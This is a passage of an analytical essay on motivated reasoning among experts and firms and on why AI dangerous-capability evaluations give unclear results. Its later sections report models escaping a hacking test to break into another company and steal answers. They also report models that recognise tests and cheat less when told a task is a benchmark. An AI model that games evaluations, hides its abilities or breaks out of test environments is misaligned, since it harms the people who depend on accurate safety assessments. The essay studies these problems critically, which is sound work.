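These motives often occur together. A person who avoids films about slaughterhouses may want to spare herself distress or to keep eating meat with a clear conscience. Grossman and Hua describe a 2025 study of meat eaters and information about the harms of meat. Its results were mixed, and its conclusions depended heavily on the details of the design. A company that puts off testing its own product may likewise fear the news, the duties that would follow from it, or both.

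People will also pay to avoid being asked for something. Van der Weele and colleagues report that sharing fell from 61% to 23% when Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber let dictators leave the game for a small fee. This fits the idea that many people share because they feel obliged to once they are in the situation, though it isn't strategic ignorance, because the dictators weren't avoiding any fact about the receiver.

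People occasionally avoid information to be generous. Someone who agrees to help a friend move house without asking how many boxes there are gives up the chance to find a reason to refuse. Grossman and Hua cite experiments by Homayoon Moradi and by Serhiy Kandul and Ilana Ritov in which some participants avoided looking at the payments to commit themselves to helping. This behaviour is rare and often disappears when the wording or the payments change slightly.

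## Do professionals and organisations show the same bias?

Most of the people in the experiments described so far were students or online workers with a few dollars at stake. Professionals have training, codes of conduct and a reputation to protect, which might make them more careful. But they also have clients who pay them and may hire them again. Researchers have studied this conflict mainly in expert witnesses and auditors, whose opinions are supposed to be impartial.

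### Two sides, one case file

In American courts, the prosecution and the defence can each hire a psychologist to assess how dangerous an offender is. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes a study of 23 Texas trials in which the prosecution's experts gave offenders much higher psychopathy scores than the defence's experts did. This difference doesn't prove that working for one side changes an expert's judgment, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them.

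Experts also choose their clients. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Most would work for either side or for the court, but 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. These 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the others.

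In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and two colleagues hired experts and assigned them to sides at random. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two scales for assessing sex offenders if they agreed to return a few weeks later and score some files for $400. A retired lawyer told half of the 108 who returned that he worked for the prosecution, and the other half that he worked for the defence. He also gave each group a short talk that slightly favoured its side. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the defence group might hear that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending.

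Everyone then scored the same files from real cases. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that only four participants guessed that the job was an experiment.

One of the scales, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), requires experts to judge traits such as whether an offender is superficially charming. The other, the Static-99R, relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions. The prosecution group gave higher scores on both, but the gap was wider on the PCL-R. Short reports a gap of 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations on the PCL-R, depending on the case, and 0.14 to 0.42 on the Static-99R, where most of the differences were not statistically significant.

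The PCL-R gap was about three points on a 40-point scale. To see what this could mean in a trial, the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in that direction in fewer than 3% of pairs. Experts often treat a score of 30 as the threshold for psychopathy, so a six-point difference can change whether an offender is labelled a psychopath.

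These results fit the idea that ambiguity allows more bias, although the scales differ in other ways too. Even with a stricter scale, experts can still choose how to present the score. Palo Alto University's *The Business of Practice* describes research on real evaluators who used the Static-99R. Defence evaluators favoured reporting the score in ways that conveyed the lowest risk, while prosecution evaluators tended to compare the offender with groups that made the risk look highest.

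### What experts stress and what they conclude

Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter varied the evidence itself in a 2016 study that Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises. They asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old who had allegedly been sexually abused. Half read a version likely to have distorted the child's answers, and half read a better one. The researchers also randomly assigned each expert to the prosecution or the defence.

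The experts planned testimony that favoured their own side when they had the better interview, but experts on both sides concentrated on the weaknesses of the badly flawed one. The side they worked for had no significant effect on how they rated the interview's quality or the child's accuracy.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found a similar pattern in Germany. They gave 159 people with training in assessing witnesses, more than half of them students, a deliberately ambiguous abuse case. Each participant first read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court. Participants working for the defence put the chance that the allegation was true at about 20% on average, compared with 27% for those working for the victim's lawyers and 28% for those working for the court.

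These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.060). The groups did differ significantly in the evidence they chose as most important (p = 0.047), with the defence group stressing reasons for doubt more than the victim's group did. Because the two p-values are so close, the study provides weak evidence of a bias in what people stress and nearly as much evidence of a bias in what they conclude. Otzipka and Volbert also report that one earlier team produced a bias with letters like these, while another used the same letters and did not. Working for one side probably biases some experts, but not reliably enough to appear in every study.

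### Auditors and their clients

Companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. The company usually proposes a value for its assets, and the auditor decides whether accounting rules allow it. This makes it easy for the auditor to ask "can I believe this?"

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors imagined auditing the company for the company itself, and half for an outsider who might invest in it. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the outsider. The first group's own valuations were also slightly more favourable to the company, but that difference was not significant.

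A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap in approvals runs from less than 1 point to about 15 points. Some of the gap may also reflect a sensible view of the job rather than bias, since an investor could lose money on a generous valuation and their adviser may have good reason to be strict. But the experiment may understate the bias in real audits. No client was going to reward or dismiss these auditors, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". They had also recently left Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after being convicted of obstructing justice.

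To find out whether people believe their biased valuations, Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment with 112 members of the public. Participants played the buyer or seller of a fictional company, or an agent advising one of them. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a valuation that the clients would never see. The researchers told the agents to be impartial and paid them extra if this valuation was within $3 million of a panel of professors' estimate of $14 million.

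Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents therefore seem to have believed much of what they had told their clients. They knew their role might have affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

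### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues varied whether people learned their side before or after the evidence, as Little and Nunnari did. Their experiments in the 1990s used the file from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver. The researchers randomly assigned one member of each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant. The two then tried to agree on a settlement, and both lost money the longer they took.

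Before negotiating, participants privately guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. In one experiment, plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 more than defendants, although both had read the same file. In another, 28% of pairs failed to settle when they knew their roles before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. A plaintiff who expects a generous judge will turn down an offer that the defendant considers fair, and then both pay for the delay.

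*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes from these experiments that the bias causes negotiations to fail and comes from selective evaluation of the information. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) had already found that larger biases strongly predicted longer strikes in a simulated negotiation. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* also describes signs of the same bias in real pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. But real negotiators may call an offer unfair as a tactic, so the private guesses are better evidence of what people believe.

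Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen applied the same idea to financial advice in *Bribing the Self* (2020). Participants recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Some learned which investment carried the commission before they evaluated the two, and others learned after evaluating them but before making their recommendation. Those who learned early recommended the investment with the commission more often.

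Whether an adviser learns about a commission before or after judging the investments matters if she wants the commission but also wants to think of herself as honest. It would make no difference if she cared only about money or only about the client. Suppose one investment is safer and the other pays more on average. If she already knows that the safer one carries the commission, she can decide that safety is what clients need. If she has already judged the other one better, she has to give advice she thinks is worse to earn the commission. Some advisers may also dislike changing their minds, which would limit the effect of a late commission even without self-deception.

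Forming an independent view first doesn't help much if a person already knows what her client wants. Moore and colleagues had half their auditors work out the correct accounting before seeing the company's version, and this made no detectable difference. Those auditors knew from the start whom they were working for. To avoid the bias, an adviser would have to evaluate the investments before looking at her commission.

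### Experience, accountability and money

Experience did not reduce bias in either of the main experiments with professionals. Murrie and colleagues found no link between experts' experience and how much the side they worked for affected them, and years in the job made no difference to the auditors' answers.

Experience may not help because professionals rarely notice the bias in themselves. After the forensic experiment, the researchers sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to the bias. Pacific Standard reports that public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that auditors, too, are often unaware how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. In surveys reviewed in *Improving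 Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators recommended willpower and introspection as remedies, but neither is much use against a bias people don't notice.

The effect of accountability depends on the audience. Having to justify a judgment can make people more careful, as Kunda noted, but people who know what their audience wants tend to shift their judgment towards it. Moore and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others in their own firm.

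Changing how people are paid may reduce the bias less than one would expect. In the experiment with the fictional company, some agents received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped for further work from the client. Private valuations were biased in all three groups, with no significant differences between them, so taking a side seems to have been enough to bias the agents. Another experiment varied how well agents knew their clients. This also had no significant effect, although agents who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased.

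None of these experiments put a career or a large sum of money at risk, so they can't show whether high stakes make people more careful or more biased. The Texas trials had serious consequences, and the gap between the two sides' PCL-R scores was about one standard deviation, wider than in Murrie's experiment. This suggests high stakes don't eliminate partisan scoring. But lawyers had chosen those experts, so the comparison doesn't show how the stakes themselves affected anyone's judgment.

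### How denial spreads through a group

Members of an organisation may reinforce one another's biases, even though they could in principle notice and correct one another's mistakes. The economist Roland Bénabou explains why in *Groupthink* (2013), using a mathematical model in which people receive bad news about a joint project. Each person can accept the news and stop investing, or ignore it and carry on. Ignoring it lets her stay hopeful, but she wastes more of her own money.

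In a simplified version with made-up numbers, a woman expects to gain 10 if the project is sound and would waste 3 of her own money by ignoring the bad news. While she waits for the outcome, her mood rises or falls by a fifth of what she expects to gain or lose.

If her colleagues accept the news, the project ends and she loses nothing. Ignoring the news would improve her mood by only 2 (a fifth of the 10 she would look forward to gaining), which isn't worth wasting 3. If her colleagues carry on, she will lose 12 through their mistakes whatever she does. Accepting the news then means dreading that loss, while ignoring it still means looking forward to a gain of 10. Ignoring it would improve her mood by 4.4 (a fifth of the difference of 22), which is worth wasting 3.

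| What her colleagues do | What she expects if she accepts the news | Improvement in mood from ignoring it | Cost of ignoring it | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the news | 0 | 2 | 3 | Accept |
| Ignore it, which harms her | −12 | 4.4 | 3 | Ignore |
| Ignore it, which benefits her | 8 | 0.4 | 3 | Accept |

If everyone is in her position, the same team can stay realistic or stay in denial, because each member has a reason to do what the others are doing. Denial spreads when colleagues' mistakes are harmful, because the harm makes the truth more painful to face. In the last row, her colleagues' misplaced effort benefits her, so she has less to dread and less reason to join them in denial.

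Bénabou also finds that denial tends to spread downwards in a hierarchy, because a leader's mistakes affect subordinates more than theirs affect the leader. His model requires people to be stuck with the consequences of what the others do, so someone who can easily resign or sell her shares has less reason to deceive herself. It doesn't require anyone to punish dissent or pressure colleagues to agree. The model shows that a group could slip into denial this way, but not how often groups do. When a company ignores a warning, its employees may have convinced themselves that all is well, or they may know better and be afraid to speak.

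### Reporting what others want to believe

Employees may also knowingly tell a manager what she hopes to hear. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2023) studied how people report facts to someone with a preferred answer. American social media users learned the correct answer to a political question, such as whether immigrants commit more crime than US citizens. They then sent either the true or the false answer to another participant, who estimated the chance that the message was true. Some senders earned more if this estimate was higher, while the others' pay did not depend on it.

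Rewarding senders for seeming truthful made them less truthful. They sent false answers about 29% of the time, compared with about 21% for senders without the reward. Rewarded senders were also 7 percentage points more likely to send a false answer when the false answer suited the receiver's party than when the truth did, even if the receivers started with the same belief about the question. Senders without the reward showed no such pattern. The 7-point estimate is imprecise, but a second experiment found a difference of 14.5 points.

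Receivers did not account for this and trusted both groups of senders equally. Most senders were willing to pay to learn the receiver's party when the question was political, and those who learned it sent more false answers. The senders were engaging in deception rather than motivated reasoning, but they did so because they expected motivated reasoning from the receivers. They were right to expect it, although they overestimated how much party loyalty would affect receivers' judgments.

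A manager who promotes the analysts she finds most credible could create the same incentive if they know which answer she hopes for. Political messages between strangers online differ greatly from reports inside a company, where people work together for years and can lose their jobs for lying. Someone may also eventually compare a report with what happened, but that discourages false reports only if the facts become clear enough to prove them wrong.

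## Why are the results of dangerous-capability evaluations often unclear?

Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to help determine whether someone could use a model to cause severe harm. A computer can often check whether the model completed a task, but the developer has to make several uncertain judgments to get from a score to a conclusion about harm.

Suppose a company asks a new model 50 questions about growing viruses. The model gets 35 right, while virologists average 30. The company must decide whether the model has crossed a threshold for giving "meaningful help" to someone making a biological weapon.

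| What the company must judge | Why the danger may be greater than the score suggests | Why it may be smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Task sample | The questions leave out the steps where the model would help most | The questions cover facts that anyone can look up |
| Elicitation | With better tools, the model might have got 45 right | The testers wrote better prompts than a novice could |
| Score | The model recognised the test and held back | The model had seen some of the answers in training |
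| Comparison with experts | The virologists had search engines and plenty of time | The virologists answered in a hurry, outside their own specialties |
| Real-world harm | A trained biologist could act on the answers | A novice would still lack materials and practical skill |
| Threshold | Saving an expert a month of work could count as meaningful help | Perhaps only help to people who would otherwise fail should count |

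These are all respectable arguments, so someone who wants a particular answer has plenty to choose from.

### Proving that a model can't do something

One success shows that a model can do a task, but repeated failures can only put an upper limit on its success rate, so it might still succeed on the next attempt.

If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

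upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model with a higher success rate than this would fail every time in fewer than 5% of such tests.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 new attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

The last column matters most for attacks that are easy to repeat, such as attempts to break into a computer network. Someone trying to grow a virus can't easily make 100 attempts.

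In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out how many trials a tester needs to show that a success rate is below a chosen limit. They find that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 attempts without a success, or 473 if the model succeeds once. Even a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have no successes in 299 attempts only 22% of the time. Tests will therefore often fail to show that a safe model is below the limit, and its developer can fairly reply that an inconclusive result isn't evidence of danger.

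A company that tests for many capabilities also has more chances to clear one by mistake. If a model is exactly at the limit on ten unrelated capabilities, testing each at the 95% level has a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest correction is to allow each test a tenth of the usual error rate, which raises the number of failures needed to clear each capability from 299 to 528.

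Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a method in which the tester checks the evidence after each attempt and stops when it is strong enough in either direction. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. The developer who reran only the bad results also stopped early, but this method avoids that developer's bias because the tester sets the stopping points for both answers in advance and counts every attempt.

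All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is often untrue when a model tries the same task repeatedly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If a model fails ten tasks ten times each, the developer has 100 failures but only ten sampled tasks. The upper bound on the share of similar tasks that the model could do may then be closer to 26% than to 3%.

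### How hard the testers tried

The bound also applies only to the tools, prompts and number of attempts that the testers used. In its only evaluation of AI research skills, Google DeepMind at first gave a model one attempt and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later recalculated the score to count several attempts, the result was about 0.72. For comparison, a model with a 15% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

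Which score is more useful depends on what people would do with the model. A programmer can run eight versions of a program and keep the best one, but someone following laboratory instructions may not know which of eight versions is right. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because developers can probably improve a model that already succeeds 10% of the time. But by mid-2025, it was giving models a single attempt at AI research tasks.

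Different testers can also get very different scores from the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for its Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests, though Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

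Meta's tests of hacking skills had a similar problem. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the model's score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model still didn't have dangerous hacking skills, so Meta's conclusion was right, but its original results didn't support it.

These examples date from 2025 or earlier, and companies may have become better at elicitation since. But a tester can always try another tool or prompt, and a developer that is pleased with a low score has little reason to keep trying. The reports companies published in 2025 described little of the elicitation, so outsiders could rarely judge how hard a company had tried.

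Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for successes that exploit flaws in the test, and it rescores them if necessary. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an extreme case in which models had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, the models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat. Giving them no credit for the stolen answers would lower their score, even though the break-in was itself evidence of considerable hacking skill.

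### Tests that have become too easy

To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer needs tasks that a dangerous model could do and the tested model can't. A test is saturated when models can do nearly everything in it. The developer can then learn little from a high score about how capable the model is, and can no longer use the test to show that the model lacks an ability.

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, illustrates the problem. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026)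 notes that only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The best models can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). But most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, because timing experts on such long tasks is slow and expensive.

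ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the usual difference between people would change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that models are improving quickly but unsure whether a particular model has reached a given level.

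The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

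In one of METR's new tasks that require judgment, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Yet Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it. Readers could stress either the lack of useful evaluations or the speed of improvement, depending on whether they wanted reassurance or were worried. There are too few such tasks to predict how fast the improvement will continue.

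Models can perform very differently on everyday work than on tests. Faisal describes an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal company data to estimate the length of real-world tasks that models could complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Results on real work may be a better guide to how useful a model is in an office, but an attacker may be able to choose tasks that suit the model.

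New tests may not give a clear answer either. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of whether a model can predict the outcomes of biology experiments. OpenAI needed results that no model could have seen in training, so it collected 21 from seven academics. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran its own benchmarks on OpenAI's latest model. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct jump in ability.

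### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would elsewhere. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses behavioural audits in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

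A small experiment measured one such change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the findings very tentative.

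Both sources concern how models behave rather than what they can do. They make deliberate failure harder to dismiss as an explanation for a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, though they don't show that any model has done this. A developer can't rule out that explanation just by repeating the test.

### What 153 novices could do in a laboratory

Even an accurate score on a written test may not show how much a model would help someone in practice. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. To carry out such a plan, they would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. A trained biologist already has much of this, so the risk from the same model could vary greatly depending on who uses it.

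*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what novices could do in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells.

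Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but AI could still have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues calculate that their experiment had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. The result is decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a doubling. It also makes it very unlikely that the AI group's true success rate was 40%, the figure the team had assumed when planning the study.

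Some other results favoured the AI group. For example, 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. This difference was not quite significant among all participants (p = 0.059), but it was among those who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was also higher in the AI group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

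Readers can cite the main result if they want to believe that AI is harmless here, or the cell cultures if they want to believe the opposite. The researchers chose the main outcome in advance, so they couldn't have picked it based on the results, but so few people completed all three tasks that it provides little information. The pooled estimate uses more of the data, but the researchers decided to calculate it only after seeing how few people had succeeded.

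One of the study's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies. That is a reason to examine the design closely, but the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. A larger limitation is that participants used models from mid-2025. They also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

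### Why staff impressions are weak evidence

When tests are saturated or slow, a developer can ask its employees how much a model helps them. Employees know their work well and can judge things a test leaves out, but people estimate poorly how much time AI saves them.

In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that software developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is not useful evidence about current models. However, the developers' estimates afterwards were wrong by about 39 percentage points, even though they had just done the work themselves and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

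Repeating the trial has become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers withheld some work from a later study because they expected AI to speed it up. Many developers also now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time taken on each task no longer measures productivity well.

In the biology trial, people who used AI became less convinced over the weeks that it had helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the three main tasks, far more than actually did. People can make all of these errors without a motive, but employees who own shares in the company or take pride in its model may also have one.

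### Thresholds that depend on a word

Even if a company knew exactly what its model could do, it would still have to decide whether that crossed the threshold. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to "meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI did not explain what score would have counted as meaningful help, and the trial with novices can't settle that either. If AI made success at a typical laboratory task 1.4 times as likely, readers could still disagree about whether the help was meaningful or modest.

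Google DeepMind wrote that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon. This leaves open whether a model that helps with most stages, most of the time, would be dangerous. OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges, although one of its systems had solved 70% of them. In most reports at the time, the company did not state what result would have changed its conclusion.

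Results can be unclear even when the threshold includes a number. Anthropic's policy, quoted in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), has a threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. METR investigated the acceleration with access to internal data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations".

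Cotra, who had no part in that investigation, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and announced a few days later that it had done so, based on the progress it expected. The result also depends on which earlier period someone chooses for comparison. Suppose that a company's models now gain 10 points a year on some index of ability. If they gained 4 points a year in the earlier period, progress is 2.5 times as fast and the company has crossed the threshold. If a slightly different choice of months gives 6 points a year, progress is only about 1.7 times as fast and the company has not crossed it.

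## When does a company gain from not testing?

A company can avoid an unwelcome result by never running the test. The dictators who didn't click the button may have been protecting their self-image, but a company can gain from ignorance even if nobody in it is deceived. Its managers may agree that a model could be dangerous and still decide that finding out would do them more harm than good. That can happen whenever customers, courts, regulators or the company's own policy treat a known danger more harshly than a possible one.

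### A free test that doesn't pay

Suppose that releasing a new model is worth 6 to a company, withholding it is worth 0, and there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous. A free test would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and if it is, the company would have to withhold it. If the company runs the test, it has a 70% chance of earning 6, for an average of 4.2.

If the company releases the model untested, it always earns 6 but loses L if the model is dangerous. L includes fines, lawsuits and lost customers, but not harm to other people. Releasing untested is therefore worth 6 − 0.3L on average, which is more than 4.2 whenever L is below 6.

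| Company's own loss (L) | Value of testing | Value of releasing untested | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.4 | Skip the test |
| 4 | 4.2 | 4.8 | Skip the test |
| 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | Either |
| 10 | 4.2 | 3.0 | Test |

The company does better by skipping the test if L is below 6, the value of releasing the model. If L is 4, the company would gain 2 even by releasing a model it knew to be dangerous, but a test result would stop it from doing so. If L is 10, the company wants to withhold a dangerous model anyway, so the test helps it. The probability of danger doesn't affect the cut-off, which is 6 whether the chance is 5% or 60%.

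The calculation leaves out harm to other people. If L is 4 and a dangerous model would cause everyone else a loss of 100, skipping the test earns the company an extra 0.6 on average and causes everyone else an average loss of 30.

A regulator could change the company's choice by making it pay for more of the harm, which raises L. The regulator could also presume that every untested model is dangerous and forbid its release. Skipping the test would then be worth 0, so the company would test even if L were 0, and would pay up to 4.2 for the test.

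The company might still choose a weak test, such as one that passes every safe model but catches only half of the dangerous ones. A model passes this test 85% of the time, and using the test is worth 5.1 − 0.15L to the company. That is again more than 4.2 whenever L is below 6, so a company that would have skipped the test now prefers the weak one. About 18% of the models that pass are dangerous. The presumption therefore works well only if the regulator also sets a standard for the test.

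### How a duty to disclose can backfire

A gentler rule would let companies decide what to test but make them publish whatever they find. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that such a rule can leave the public knowing less. In the paper's model, companies can pay to learn how harmful their products are. Some can test more cheaply than others, and customers can't see who has tested.

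In a simplified example with made-up numbers, half of all products are harmless and worth $100 to a customer, while the rest are harmful and worth $60. Customers pay what they expect a product to be worth. Testing costs $5 per sale for half of the companies and $25 for the other half.

| | Company must disclose what it knows | Company may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Price after a good result | $100 | $100 |
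| Price after a bad result | $60 | $73 |
| Price without a test | $80 | $73 |
| Average gain from testing, before its cost | $0 | $13 |

If companies must disclose what they know, customers infer that a silent company hasn't tested, and they pay the average value of $80. A company that tests gets $100 or $60 with equal probability, which also averages $80. Testing doesn't raise the expected price, so no company will pay even $5 for a test, and there are no results to disclose.

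If companies may stay silent, those with cheap tests run them, publish the good results and hide the bad ones. Customers suspect silent companies, but many of these haven't tested, so the price of their products falls only to $73. Hiding a bad result therefore earns a company $13 more than admitting it. Customers can identify a quarter of all products as harmless, which they could not do under the stricter rule.

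In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, a duty to disclose makes companies reveal every danger they discover, but it also leads them to test less, though not necessarily to stop. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can therefore be better for society.

Companies with expensive tests make silence less suspicious, the same effect that inattentive people had in the dictator game. In a 1985 paper, Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied the case where testing is free. A silent company then has no innocent excuse, so customers assume the worst, and companies test and disclose the results voluntarily. A duty to disclose test results can change this by making "we never tested" believable, and some companies may then prefer not to test.

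Legal liability can also change a company's incentive to test. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell show that the two disclosure rules then have the same effect, because customers expect compensation and no longer care how risky the product is. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took too little care. Companies in the model take just enough care to avoid paying, so customers care about the risk again and the two rules have different effects.

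Strict liability would work less well for a catastrophe caused by AI. Most victims might never have bought anything from the company. The company also can't pay out more than it owns, which limits L however large the harm.

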